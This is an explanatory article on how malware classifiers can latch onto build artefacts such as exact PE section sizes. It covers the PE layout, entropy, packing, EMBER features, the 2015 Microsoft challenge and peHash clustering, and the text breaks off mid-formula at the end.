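# Spurious but predictive artefacts in malware classifiers: when section sizes and other build traces identify a campaign

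## Windows program files, packing and malware classifiers

Malware classifiers are programs that sort files into harmful and harmless ones, or into kinds of malware. Many of them work from measurements of the file, such as its length, the system functions it uses and how random its bytes look. Some of these measurements reflect what the program does, while others are build artefacts, traces of how somebody produced the file. One build artefact is the exact size of the block that holds an encrypted payload, the malicious program carried inside an outer file. A block of 71,168 bytes is no more dangerous than one of 71,680, but for a few days or weeks the exact size can identify nearly all the files that one operator is sending out, and hardly any others. Once the operator rebuilds the files, that size no longer matches anything. Analysts differ over whether such a number is evidence or a defect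 in the classifier. Following the disagreement requires knowing how Windows lays out program files, how malware authors disguise them, and what the classifier is being used to find out.

### The layout of a PE file

Windows uses the Portable Executable (PE) format for programs (.exe) and for the shared libraries (.dll) that programs load. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) describe a PE file as a set of standard headers followed by one or more sections. In *The Polymorphism Maze*, Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues divide PE files more finely, into twelve components, and measure how often each occurs in 66,160 malware samples.

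A Windows program file starts with a DOS header and a small DOS stub, which Windows keeps only for compatibility with MS-DOS. About two-thirds of the samples then have a Rich header, an undocumented record of the versions of the tools that built the file's parts. The COFF header comes next and contains the processor type, the number of sections and a creation timestamp. The optional header, which every program has despite its name, holds the version of the linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program), the address where execution starts and several sizes. The data directories follow it and list pointers to structures such as the table of imported functions. An author can falsify many of these fields. Vitale and colleagues found the same timestamp, 1 June 2019 at 5:56:28 a.m., in every sample of one family, obit, although the contents differed.

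The section table, which comes last in the headers, lists the name, position and size of each section, a named block that holds code, data or resources such as icons. By convention, code goes into a section named .text and data into .data or .rdata, but the Windows loader, the part of the system that copies a program into memory and starts it, does not rely on these names. Tools that build files can therefore use other names. For instance, the compression tool UPX puts its compressed data in a section named UPX1 and reserves memory with an empty one named UPX0.

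The sections follow the headers. Anyone can append more bytes after the last section, and many files have this extra data, called the overlay. The headers do not describe the overlay, so the loader ignores it, but the program can still open its own file on disk and read it. Self-extracting archives work this way. Vitale and colleagues found overlays in 47% of the samples they examined. In the most extreme case, a 2.56 KB program had a 454 MB overlay.

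Each entry in the section table gives a raw size, which is the number of bytes the section occupies on disk, and a virtual size, which is the number it occupies in memory. If the virtual size is larger, zeros fill the remainder, according to Microsoft's *IMAGE_SECTION_HEADER* page. Every PE file declares a file alignment, and each raw size must be a multiple of it. According to Microsoft's *IMAGE_OPTIONAL_HEADER32 structure (winnt.h)*, the alignment is a power of two between 512 bytes and 64 KB, with 512 bytes as the default.

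In an example from Anderson and Roth, the .text section of one file has a virtual size of 3,270 bytes. Six blocks of 512 bytes would hold only 3,072, so the section takes seven blocks, which gives it a raw size of 3,584 and leaves 314 bytes of slack. Because of this rounding, two sections whose contents differ by a few dozen bytes often have the same raw size.

### Entropy

Encrypted data looks random, and entropy puts a number on that. Shannon's formula, applied to the bytes of a file or section, is

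H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of bytes that have the value i, and the sum runs over the 256 values a byte can take. A block made entirely of zeros has an entropy of 0. A block with two byte values in equal number has an entropy of 1 bit per byte, and a block in which all 256 values are equally common reaches the maximum of 8. Compressed or well-encrypted data comes close to 8. English text averages about 4.7 and machine code usually falls between 5 and 7, according to Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*.

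Mantovani and colleagues also measured how entropy rises with the length of the encryption key. They took 1,000 PE files from popular applications and encrypted the code section of each with a random repeating key, using XOR, a simple reversible operation on bits. The unencrypted code had an average entropy of about 6.2. A one-byte key did not change the entropy, because it replaces each byte value with one other value throughout, so the set of frequencies stays the same. A two-byte key raised the average to 6.7, and a three-byte key raised it to about 7.0, the threshold that common tools use to separate ordinary from encrypted content.

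Malware authors can easily evade an entropy threshold by padding encrypted data with many copies of the same byte, which lowers the entropy and lengthens the section. Mantovani and colleagues ran 50,000 malicious files in which no section had an entropy of 7.0 or more and found that over 30% still restored hidden code in memory.

### Packing, and why file hashes fail

A packer is a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short piece of code to restore it at run time. Mantovani and colleagues call a file packed if it contains its original code in a form the processor cannot execute, and later recovers and runs that code. Code whose instructions have only been tangled to make them hard to read is obfuscated, not packed. Packing began as a way to save disk space, and legitimate companies use it to protect their software from copying and study, so packing alone does not make a file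 malicious.

Estimates of how much malware is packed depend on the detection method. In tests by Vitale and colleagues, two tools that look for the signatures of known packers flagged 23.7% and 36.5% of samples. A machine-learning detector, which can also catch packers that criminals write for their own use, flagged 84.3%. They treat these figures as lower and upper bounds.

Packing is useful to malware authors partly because it is easy to repeat. The packer can encrypt the same payload with a new key for every copy, so the bytes on disk differ even though the program that finally runs is identical. This prevents defenders from recognising the file by its hash, which is the simplest method. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing one byte produces an entirely different string. A list of known bad hashes therefore blocks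 only exact copies, and every victim can receive a file whose hash no defender has seen. However, many ciphers change the payload's bytes but not its length, so a section can stay the same size across copies with different hashes.

Re-encryption explains only part of the variety. Vitale and colleagues compared the components of samples within each of 743 families. In 454 families, no component was identical in at least three-quarters of the sample pairs. Packing seems to explain little of the difference between these families and the rest, since signature tools detected it in 40.1% of samples in the 454 families and 38.4% in the others. Some malware authors changed much less between samples. About a quarter of all samples became exact duplicates of at least one other sample once the researchers removed the overlay.

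### Three questions to ask about a file

A family is a set of malware samples derived from the same code base. A campaign is a set of samples that one operator builds and distributes in one operation, often within days or weeks. Classifiers can perform three tasks. Detection separates malware from benign files, family classification assigns a malicious file to the code base it came from, and campaign identification links a file to others from the same operation.

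Detecting malware, identifying its family and identifying its campaign are different tasks. Two criminal groups can buy the same malware and run separate campaigns with it, and one group can send out two families in the same week. A campaign ends, while a family can last for years and detection is always needed. A feature that stays constant for three weeks may be all an investigator of one campaign needs, but a detector also has to recognise next year's malware.

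### How a static classifier uses a number

A static classifier labels a file without running it, so it can block the file before any of the code executes. Its inputs are features, which are measured properties of the file such as a section's raw size or entropy, or whether the file imports a particular function. During training, a learning algorithm receives the features of many files and the correct label for each, and builds a rule that reproduces the labels.

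In malware research the rule is often a set of decision trees. Each branching point in a tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the file left or right. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds a score. The algorithm picks the feature and threshold that best separate the labels in the training data, whether or not the feature bears on the program's behaviour. Suppose that the files of one campaign all have a payload section with a raw size of 71,168 bytes. One branching point can test whether the size is above 70,656 and the next whether it is at most 71,168. With the usual alignment of 512 bytes, only one value lies in that interval, so two comparisons isolate the campaign.

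Practical systems use gradient boosting, which adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Setting a minimum number of training files per leaf limits how small a group of files a tree can single out. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) required at least 100 training files in every leaf of their malware detector, but only 10 in their family classifier. A campaign with 40 training files could therefore have its own leaf in the family classifier but not in the detector.

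### EMBER and EMBER2024

The standard example of a static feature set is EMBER, which Anderson and Roth released in 2018. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes it as a common benchmark and a standard definition of features. The original dataset contains measurements and hashes of 1.1 million PE files, but not the files themselves. Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did, and they admit that this makes the dataset relatively easy. The test files all date from the last two months of 2017, after all the training files, which makes the evaluation a time-ordered test. In this test, a plain boosted-tree model caught about 93% of the malware while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign files.

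The second version of the feature set describes each file with 2,381 numbers, which Gravereaux and Islam (2025) sort into nine groups in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*.

| Group | Numbers | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 1,280 | Libraries and system functions that the program uses |
| Byte histogram | 256 | How often each byte value occurs |
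| Byte-entropy histogram | 256 | Byte values together with the entropy around them |
| Sections | 255 | Names, sizes, entropies and properties of sections |
| Exports | 128 | Functions that the file offers to other programs |
| Strings | 104 | Statistics on readable text |
| Headers | 62 | Timestamp, linker version, declared sizes and similar fields |
| Data directories | 30 | Sizes and positions of tables such as imports and resources |
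| General information | 10 | File size, number of imports and the like |

A decision tree needs numbers in fixed positions, but section names are free text, so Anderson and Roth use the hashing trick. A hash function assigns each section name to one of 50 positions, and the section's raw size goes into that position. They do the same for entropy and virtual size, which gives three blocks of 50 numbers. The vector therefore contains the exact raw size of .text, unless another section name in the same file hashes to the same position, in which case the two values merge. Each size's position also depends on the section's name. Vitale and colleagues describe a family, lebreat, that replaces the usual UPX section names with random strings but leaves the contents unchanged, so the same size would land in different positions from one copy to the next.

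EMBER2024, the successor to EMBER, contains 3.2 million files that Joyce and colleagues gathered over 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024. It includes Android, Linux and PDF files as well as Windows programs. They trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the last 12. To limit repetition, they discarded any file that closely resembled one they had already chosen from the same week. The feature vector has grown to 2,568 numbers. Fewer of them encode section names, but the vector now includes the ratio of each section's raw size to the size of the whole file and to its own virtual size. The raw data now also include the size and entropy of the overlay, and there are new features for the Rich header and for digital signatures, including the gap between the signing and compilation dates. EMBER2024 therefore records more about how a file was built than EMBER did.

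Joyce and colleagues label the same files for several tasks, so their results show how difficulty varies by task. Their detector caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set while wrongly flagging 1% of benign files. Their family classifier chose the right family out of 2,358 for 67.97% of files. The dataset has no campaign labels. The closest label is the threat group behind a file, but only 16,170 files have one, and 14,978 of those are labelled Gamaredon. A classifier for the six groups with enough examples correctly identified, on average, 55% of each group's files.

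### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) defines spurious correlations as features that correlate with the target but have no semantic meaning. The usual reference for security is *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020). It gives the example of a network attack detector trained on data in which most attacks come from one region. The detector may learn to recognise a range of internet addresses instead of attacks. The paper also reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences, a fifth of which had this problem. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to PE files and counts the DOS header, the slack between sections and the overlay among the parts that should not matter to a malware detector.

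The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

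Calling a correlation spurious is a claim about its meaning and requires knowledge of the subject, whereas calling a feature a shortcut is a claim about what happens under new conditions, which can be tested. A meaningless feature may keep working as long as nobody changes the way files are built, so an analyst can know that a feature is spurious for a given purpose without knowing when it will fail.

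The Adobe Malware Classifier, a tool from 2012, used seven features, one of them the virtual size of the file's second section. Its benign examples were largely files from Windows itself, and critics suspected that it had learned to separate Windows files from all others. When Anderson and Roth ran it on the EMBER test set, it wrongly flagged 53% of benign files as malware. They leave open how much of this came from the choice of benign files and how much from the age of the training data.

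Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the question. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did much worse on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. The token is a shortcut for diagnosis, but it would be useful evidence for an archivist who wants to know where an unlabelled scan was taken. Arp and colleagues make the same point about security, writing that spurious correlations in one setting "may be considered a valid signal in another". They advise researchers to define the objective in advance and then check whether the correlations the system has learned fit it.

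By that standard, the raw size of a payload section is spurious in a detector, because harmless files can also have sections of any size. The aim of campaign identification is to work out who built which files together, so a trace of the build is relevant. Family classification is a less clear case, because the size belongs to one build of the malware and a family usually goes through many builds.

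## How a section size comes to identify a campaign

The raw size of a payload section can stay the same across a whole campaign, even when the key changes, because the size after encryption and alignment depends only on the payload's length. The example used throughout the next three parts is invented, including its figures.

### From payload to raw size

An operator has a malicious program of 183,217 bytes and wants to send every victim a different file. For each copy, the packer draws a new random key, encrypts the program with the AES cipher, and stores the result in its own section. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and 183,217 is one more than a multiple of 16, so the packer has to pad the last block. The standard padding method, described in *Cryptographic Message Syntax* (Housley, 2009), adds between 1 and 16 bytes, each holding the number of bytes added. Here it adds fifteen bytes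 with the value 15, which brings the encrypted payload to 183,232 bytes. With a file alignment of 512 bytes, the section then takes up 183,296 bytes on disk (358 × 512).

For a payload of L bytes, the whole calculation is

raw size = 512 × ⌈16 × (⌊L / 16⌋ + 1) / 512⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. The key does not appear in it. Every copy has a new hash and almost entirely new bytes in the payload section, and every copy has a raw size of 183,296.

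Other ways of preparing the payload change the number, but most of them still give one number for the whole campaign.

| What the packer does | Bytes stored | Raw size |
|---|---|---|
| AES with standard padding | 183,232 | 183,296 |
| Stream cipher or XOR | 183,217 | 183,296 |
| AES, then encoding as Base64 text | 244,312 | 244,736 |
| Compression to 109,930 bytes, then AES | 109,936 | 110,080 |
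| 0 to 4,095 random bytes added, then AES | varies | nine values, 183,296 to 187,392 |
| AES on a rebuilt payload of 184,905 bytes | 184,912 | 185,344 |

A stream cipher combines the payload with a key-dependent sequence byte by byte, so the output is exactly as long as the input. In this example, rounding to 512 hides the 15-byte difference from AES. The virtual sizes still differ if the packer records the unrounded length there, as linkers commonly do. With a stream cipher, a virtual size of 183,217 points to one payload length, while a raw size of 183,296 fits 512 possible lengths.

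Compressing before encryption also gives a constant length, as long as the operator uses the same compressor and settings on the same payload. The length then depends on the content, so if the operator writes a different victim number into each copy before compressing it, the compressed length may vary by a few bytes. The raw size usually stays the same, because rounding absorbs such small changes. Compressing after encryption barely reduces the size, because random-looking data does not compress.

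Only the last two rows of the table break the pattern. Random padding takes the operator a few lines of code and spreads the copies over nine sizes, none of which covers more than one copy in eight. A rebuild, in which the operator compiles a new version of the payload, moves the whole campaign to a new size at once. A very small change may leave the size the same, because the original payload could grow by 78 bytes or shrink by 433 and still fit the same number of blocks.

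A payload sometimes shares a section with other data. Sophos' *HeartCrypt's wholesale impersonation effort* describes a packing service that hides criminals' malware inside legitimate applications. HeartCrypt encrypts the payload with XOR and adds it to the host program's resources, next to icons and images. The raw size of the resource section would therefore vary with the host program even when the payload stays the same. The more useful measure in such files is the size of the individual resource, which the file records without rounding.

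### Why a learner picks the value

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 files, 1,000 of them from the campaign. Fifty of the campaign's files come from an earlier build and have a different section size.

| | Raw size 183,296 | Any other size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other files | 2 | 8,998 | 9,000 |

Chance can explain the two matches among the other files. There are 2,048 multiples of 512 up to one megabyte. If the payload-like sections in the 9,000 files were spread evenly over those sizes, about four would have any given size.

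Shannon's formula also measures how uncertain a label is. With one campaign file in ten, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits per file. Information gain is the amount by which a test reduces that figure, and it is one of the standard criteria by which a tree-building algorithm compares possible tests. Among the 952 files with the value, almost no uncertainty remains (0.022 bits). Among the 9,048 without it, 0.049 bits remain. The gain is therefore

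0.469 − (0.0952 × 0.022 + 0.9048 × 0.049) ≈ 0.42 bits

or 90% of everything there was to learn about the label. A trait that has more to do with behaviour would usually do worse. Take a system function that 90% of the campaign's files import, along with 20% of the others. Testing for it yields about 0.14 bits.

Decision trees, however, usually choose one threshold at a time, so the size looks less useful at first. If two-thirds of the other files have smaller sections and one-third have larger ones, a single cut just below 183,296 yields only about 0.13 bits, slightly less than the imported function. A greedy algorithm would therefore test for the import first. Among the files that import the function, a third belong to the campaign, and the same cut now yields about 0.33 bits if size and import are otherwise unrelated. A second cut just above the value then isolates the campaign. The size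 can therefore contribute most of a tree's information gain without appearing at the top of it. A minimum leaf size would not prevent this either, because 952 files are well above the 100 per leaf that Joyce and colleagues required of their detector.

Removing near-duplicates, as Joyce and colleagues did, may not help much. They measured similarity with TLSH, a hash that gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Copies that consist mostly of the same payload encrypted with different keys share few bytes, so many would probably pass this filter even though their section sizes are identical.

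### Rare campaigns and rebuilt payloads

On this training set, a rule that flags every file with a raw size of 183,296 looks excellent. Its precision, the share of flagged files that belong to the campaign, is 950 out of 952, or 99.8%. Its recall, the share of the campaign that it finds, is 95%.

Precision depends on how common the campaign is, though, and a tenth of all files is far more than any campaign would account for in ordinary traffic. With a share π of campaign files, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f,

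precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here r is 0.95 and f is 2 in 9,000. Suppose that only one file in 10,000 belongs to the campaign. In a stream of a million files, the rule then flags 95 of the 100 campaign files and about 222 of the 999,900 others. Precision falls to 30%, even though the rule and the campaign are the same.

Even the 30% is a loose estimate, because it rests on two files. Two matches in a sample of 9,000 give a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate of about 0.003% to 0.08%, so precision in the stream could be anywhere from 11% to 78%. An analyst who wants to use the rule outside the training set needs many more unrelated files to narrow that range. If the analyst adds a second condition that every campaign file meets but only one in twenty of the false matches does, precision rises to about 90%.

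A rebuild does more damage. Suppose the operator compiles a new payload of 184,905 bytes and sends out 1,000 new files, all with a raw size of 185,344. The rule finds none of them, so its recall on the new wave is zero, while the false alarms continue. A tree with the two cuts described above would put the new files in the leaf for larger sections. If half of the earlier build's 50 files were there too, that leaf would hold 25 campaign files out of 3,023, so the tree would confidently misclassify each new file, giving it a less than 1% chance of belonging to the campaign.

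Someone with only the old data would see no sign of this. The usual check is a random split, in which the analyst trains on, say, four fifths of the files and tests on the rest. Both parts then contain the same builds. About 200 campaign files end up in the test part and 190 of them have the familiar size, so the rule again scores 95% recall with almost no false alarms. Repeating the split with other random choices, as cross-validation does, gives the same result each time.

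Overall accuracy can hide the failure even on new data. In a test set of the 1,000 rebuilt files and 9,000 others, the rule misses the entire campaign but still labels 8,998 files correctly, an accuracy of almost 90%.

A time-ordered test reveals the problem only if a rebuild falls between the training files and the test files. Training on several builds does not solve it, because the tree can put each known size in its own leaf and still have no rule for the next build's size.

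### The Microsoft challenge of 2015

The best-known evidence that section sizes can classify malware comes from a contest that Microsoft ran in 2015 on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* by Ronen, Radu and colleagues (2018), the organisers' account, reports that the data came to nearly half a terabyte from more than 20,000 samples, and notes that it had become a standard benchmark. Contestants had to assign each sample to one of nine families, a task closer to family classification than to campaign identification. They had labels for 10,868 training files, but Microsoft withheld the labels of the 10,873 test files.

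For every sample, the contestants received a hexadecimal dump of the bytes and a listing of the instructions produced by IDA Pro, a program that translates machine code back into readable form. Microsoft had removed the PE headers so that nobody could run the malware, as Ahmadi, Ulyanov and colleagues (2015) explain in *Novel Feature Extraction, Selection and Fusion for Effective Malware Family Classification*. This also removed the section table, but IDA Pro begins each line of its listing with the name of the section, so anyone could count the lines that start with .text or .data to get a rough measure of each section's size.

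The line count is a rough measure because a line can cover one byte or many. IDA Pro cannot translate an encrypted payload into sensible instructions, so it mostly lists the payload as raw data. The payload in the constructed example would take 183,232 lines at one byte per line and 45,808 at four. Still, copies that differ only in the key would tend to have similar line counts.

More than 370 teams took part, according to *DAEMON* (2020), a paper on another classifier for the same data. The contest scored them by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gave to the correct family. The winners reached 0.00283, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.7% for the correct family. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the winning team relied on byte and instruction sequences and combined several classifiers.

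In the 2015 paper, Ahmadi and three members of the team that came third measured how well each kind of feature did alone. Chen, Brophy and Ward later took section sizes from the same listings for *Malware Classification Using Static Disassembly and Machine Learning* (2022). They started with the raw size, the virtual size and the ratio of the two for 282 section names, and kept the 25 most useful of these 846 numbers.

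| Features | How many | Accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line counts and shares per section | 25 | 98.99% | Ahmadi and colleagues |
| Counts of Windows functions | 796 | 98.43% | Ahmadi and colleagues |
| Size of the hexadecimal dump and its start address | 2 | 85.25% | Ahmadi and colleagues |
| Section sizes and their ratios | 25 | 97.75% | Chen and colleagues |
| Sizes of the two text files and their ratio | 3 | 93.52% | Chen and colleagues |
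| Sequences of four instructions | 5,000 | 99.08% | Chen and colleagues |
| Sequences of four Windows functions | 5,000 | 57.96% | Chen and colleagues |

Always naming the largest family, Kelihos_ver3, would be right 27% of the time. Ahmadi and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and Chen and colleagues tested on a held-out fifth of the files, so small differences between the two groups' figures mean little. Within each group's results, classifiers using a few dozen size measurements were almost as accurate as those using thousands of instruction sequences. In Ahmadi and colleagues' results, they were also more accurate than classifiers using nearly 800 counts of system functions.

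Packing probably explains part of this. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a sample packed with ASPack whose listing contains only a few instructions and no calls to Windows functions. Code-based features capture little from such a file, but its section sizes can still be measured. Chen and colleagues found calls hard to recover even without packing, because many compilers route them through small intermediate pieces of code that hide the order of the calls.

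The contest results do not show whether the classifiers had learned build sizes of the kind in the constructed example. A family can have typical section sizes because its code base is large or small, which is a property of the malware and survives many rebuilds. It can also have a few exact sizes because the samples come from a few builds, and both produce high accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the most important sections were mainly standard ones, such as .text, .data and .rdata, rather than sections with unusual names that might hold a payload. They expect their features to become less effective as the number of families grows.

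The two explanations cannot be separated by date in the contest data, because Microsoft removed the headers, which contained the creation timestamps. The organisers also appear to have divided the files into training and test sets by the first character of their hash-like names, which amounts to a random split. The winning score therefore measures how well a classifier recognises further files from the same collection.

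Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, in *Navigating Concept Drift and Packing Complexity in Malware Family Classification*, give some idea of how much accuracy can fall when a classifier is tested on files newer than its training data. Their classifier, which reads the first 200 instructions of a file, reached 97.93% accuracy in cross-validation on the Microsoft data. On BODMAS, a collection of dated samples, they trained on files from August 2019 to June 2020 and tested on files from the following months, where accuracy was 89.55%. The dates may not explain the whole difference, because BODMAS is a different collection and they used its 20 largest families instead of nine. The classifier also reads instructions, so these results are not direct evidence about section sizes.

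### Constant sizes in a real operation

The closest real counterpart to the constructed example is in a July 2026 threat report, *Cross-Platform Rust Loader Delivers Modified Sliver Implant via Cloud Storage Abuse* (Seligman, 2026). It describes malware that an operator stored in another company's misconfigured cloud storage in four waves between June 2024 and June 2026. A loader, a small program that fetches other malware, downloads an encrypted payload, decrypts it and runs it. The payload is a modified version of Sliver, an open-source tool for controlling computers remotely.

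Seligman recovered 17 loaders for Windows and four kinds of Linux machine. The operator used a tool to patch a new key and file path into a finished template rather than compiling each loader separately, so loaders from the same build are identical outside the patched area. The three Windows loaders have different hashes but the same size, 1,380,352 bytes, and differ only within a 270-byte window.

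The 13 encrypted payloads follow the same pattern. In the table, "shellcode" means raw machine code without a file header.

| Payload for | Payloads | Different keys | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM, 32-bit | 2 | 2 | 10,682,368 |
| ARM, 64-bit | 3 | 3 | 10,747,904 |
| Intel, 32-bit | 3 | 3 | 10,694,656 |
| Intel, 64-bit | 2 | 2 | 11,493,376 |
| Intel, 64-bit, as shellcode | 3 | 3 | 11,746,524 (two) and 11,747,036 (one) |

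Within each row, every payload has its own key, yet the size is constant in four of the five rows. The operator used AES in CFB mode, which turns it into a stream cipher and so leaves the length unchanged. In the fifth row, one shellcode payload is 512 bytes longer than the other two.

The report also describes a loader for 32-bit Intel machines from about two years before the others. It is 1,381,524 bytes, while the two from 2026 are each 1,444,352 bytes and start execution at a different address. Seligman calls the change "a rebuild, not a re-key". A rule based on the size of the 2024 loader would have missed both later ones.

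The payload sizes were more stable. One of the three payloads for 64-bit ARM machines dates from the 2024 wave and contacts a different server from the other two, but all three are exactly the same size, so that size lasted two years. All 13 payloads came from the same version of the Go compiler. The four sizes of the ordinary program files are also exact multiples of 4,096, which suggests that rounding absorbed small changes such as a new server name.

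These are sizes of whole files, and the payload is downloaded separately rather than stored in a section of the loader. Most of the files are for Linux. The arithmetic is the same, but the report does not show that a section size would have distinguished this operation from millions of unrelated files. Seligman's detection rules do not use the sizes. They match text inside the files, such as the name of the decryption function and the folder where the loader writes the payload. The report describes some of the loader's text traces as stable across builds.

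Analysts can match files on raw section size with a single condition, such as `pe.sections[3].raw_data_size == 183296`, in YARA, a widely used tool for writing rules that recognise files. Structural fingerprints such as peHash, which computes a hash from a file's layout instead of all its bytes, rely on the same regularity.

Size can also help detect malware when something else, such as the file's name, has already narrowed the possibilities. *YARA Rules to Detect Uncommon System File Sizes* (Florian Roth, 2015) gives rules for malware that borrows the name of a Windows system file. One flags any program called smss.exe that is smaller than 40 KB or larger than 140 KB, because the genuine file falls within that range. The rules raised only a few false alarms on a collection of harmless files. Because the ranges are based on known legitimate programs, rebuilding the malware defeats the rules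 only if the new file happens to have a size within the expected range.

None of these cases shows a trained classifier relying on one exact payload size. The contest papers show classifiers that do well with sizes, and Seligman's report shows sizes that stay constant while keys change. The constructed example combines the two. A classifier that relies on one exact size could easily exist without anyone reporting it, because researchers usually publish a feature's overall importance, not the thresholds at which the trees split it. A high importance score for a section's size doesn't show whether the trees separate large files from small ones or pick out the exact value 183,296.

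## The case for using build artefacts as evidence

An analyst who wants to know which files came from the same operation can use a classifier that picks out the exact value 183,296. Attackers reuse tools, project settings and habits because a new way of building malware takes work to set up. A number unrelated to what a file does can therefore still help to show who built it, just as a chipped typewriter key can show that two documents came from one machine. Forensic work often needs only that link, and other evidence can establish whether the files are harmful. According to Virus Bulletin's *Rich headers* (2020), researchers who face new or rare malware look for every clue that might explain its context or lead them to similar samples.

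### Clustering by size and entropy

*Automated clustering of unknown executables* (Sandilands, 2009) described how the antivirus company Authentium might cope with the tens of thousands of suspicious programs it received every day. Sandilands distinguished data, such as a million files with a hash for each, from information, such as the same files sorted into families with known behaviour. He was convinced that the millions of samples a year came from fewer than a few thousand families, so analysts could save time by sorting files into groups and examining a few from each.

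The article describes each file by twelve measurements, none of which requires looking at the code. Seven are the size of the file and the size and entropy of each of its first three sections. The others are the number of sections, the position of the PE header, the amount of appended data, the section in which execution starts, and whether the file is a library. Sandilands scaled each measurement to a range from −1 to 1, so that each file becomes a point in twelve-dimensional space. A clustering algorithm called fuzzy c-means then groups nearby points. It gives every file a degree of membership in every cluster and repeatedly adjusts the clusters to fit the points better. The user must choose the number of clusters in advance.

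Sandilands tested the method on 1,233 files that Authentium's scanner had labelled with ten malware names, and asked for 15 clusters. Ten clusters held 66 to 179 files each, and every file within a cluster had the same name. The method separated two variants of one family, Allaple.C and Allaple.J. The remaining clusters held about two dozen files, which seemed to be corrupted or unrelated to their names.

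The test was small, and because the names came from the company's own signatures, it shows only that the clusters agree with those signatures. Sandilands called the result promising but did not recommend the method for classification, and wanted analysts to check samples from every cluster.

The method measures distance, so it does not need identical sizes. The files in the test ranged from 2,346 to 293,760 bytes. The rebuild in the constructed example added 2,048 bytes to the payload section, only 0.7% of that range, so the rebuilt file would probably stay in its cluster. However, unrelated files of about the same size and entropy would also be close to it.

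### Turning section properties into one hash

Four months before Sandilands's article, Wicherski (2009) proposed a stricter method in *peHash* that reduces a file's structure to a single hash. Wicherski gave the algorithm as pseudocode, which Panov (2016) later turned into a program in *Implementation of a Hash Function for Portable Executable Based on Structural Information*. The algorithm collects a few bytes from each of the following properties.

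| Property | How peHash reduces it | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| File flags, such as whether the file is a library | XOR the two bytes together | 1 |
| Subsystem (graphical program, command line, driver) | XOR the two bytes together | 1 |
| Initial stack size | Round up to a multiple of 4,096, drop the lowest byte, XOR the rest | 1 |
| Initial heap size | Treat like the stack size | 1 |
| Each section's address in memory | Drop the lowest 9 bits | 3 |
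| Each section's raw size | Drop the lowest 8 bits | 3 |
| Each section's flags, such as permission to run code | Drop the lower two bytes, XOR the rest | 1 |
| How well each section compresses | Give a score from 0 to 7 | 1 |

The peHash is the SHA-1 hash of a string of bytes, four for the file as a whole and eight for each section, so the string is 36 bytes long for a file with four sections. The program calculates a section's compression score by compressing the section with bzip2, dividing the new length by the old one, multiplying by 7 and rounding, with 7 as the maximum. Encrypted data does not compress, so an encrypted payload scores 7 whatever the key.

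In the constructed example, dropping the lowest eight bits turns a raw size of 183,296 into 716. A new key changes none of peHash's inputs, so all copies have the same peHash if the packer leaves the rest of the file's structure alone. After the rebuild, the size becomes 724 and the peHash changes completely. Because a peHash is a SHA-1 value, it cannot show that two files nearly match, as a distance can.

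Dropping the low bits makes the hash tolerate small edits to the header. Panov describes a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote access, with four variants whose headers add 16, 32, 48 or 64 to the raw size of one section. A correct peHash gives the original and all four variants the same value. A public version of the code, which several analysis tools had adopted, kept the bits it should have dropped and produced five values. It also read the processor type instead of the subsystem. Analysts therefore cannot safely compare peHash values unless they know which program computed them.

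Panov also proposed an extended version that adds properties an attacker can change only by relinking the program, such as the file alignment.

According to Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021) in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, Wicherski evaluated peHash by applying it to two collections and comparing the resulting groups with labels from the antivirus engine ClamAV.

| Collection | Samples | Groups | Groups with conflicting labels |
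|---|---|---|---|
| mwcollect Alliance | 184,538 | 10,937 | 282 (2.6%) |
| Arbor Networks | 90,105 | 21,343 | 322 (1.5%) |

Groups averaged 17 samples in the first collection and four in the second. Wicherski examined the groups with conflicting labels by hand and found no unrelated malware in any of them, so the conflicts came from the labels. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas note that this does not rule out errors, since unrelated files can also share a label, but they consider the error rate extremely low. Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) later tested peHash in *MOTIF*, using labels from expert reports, and measured a precision of 99.8%.

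Joyce, Raff and Nicholas trust peHash enough to check classifiers with it. Finding out a sample's family can take an analyst ten hours, whereas grouping samples by peHash is quick and needs no labels. If every peHash group belongs to one family, a classifier that splits a group between two families must have made a mistake. Recall here measures how well a classifier keeps the members of a family together, and they prove that

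true recall ≤ recall against the peHash groups + ε / m

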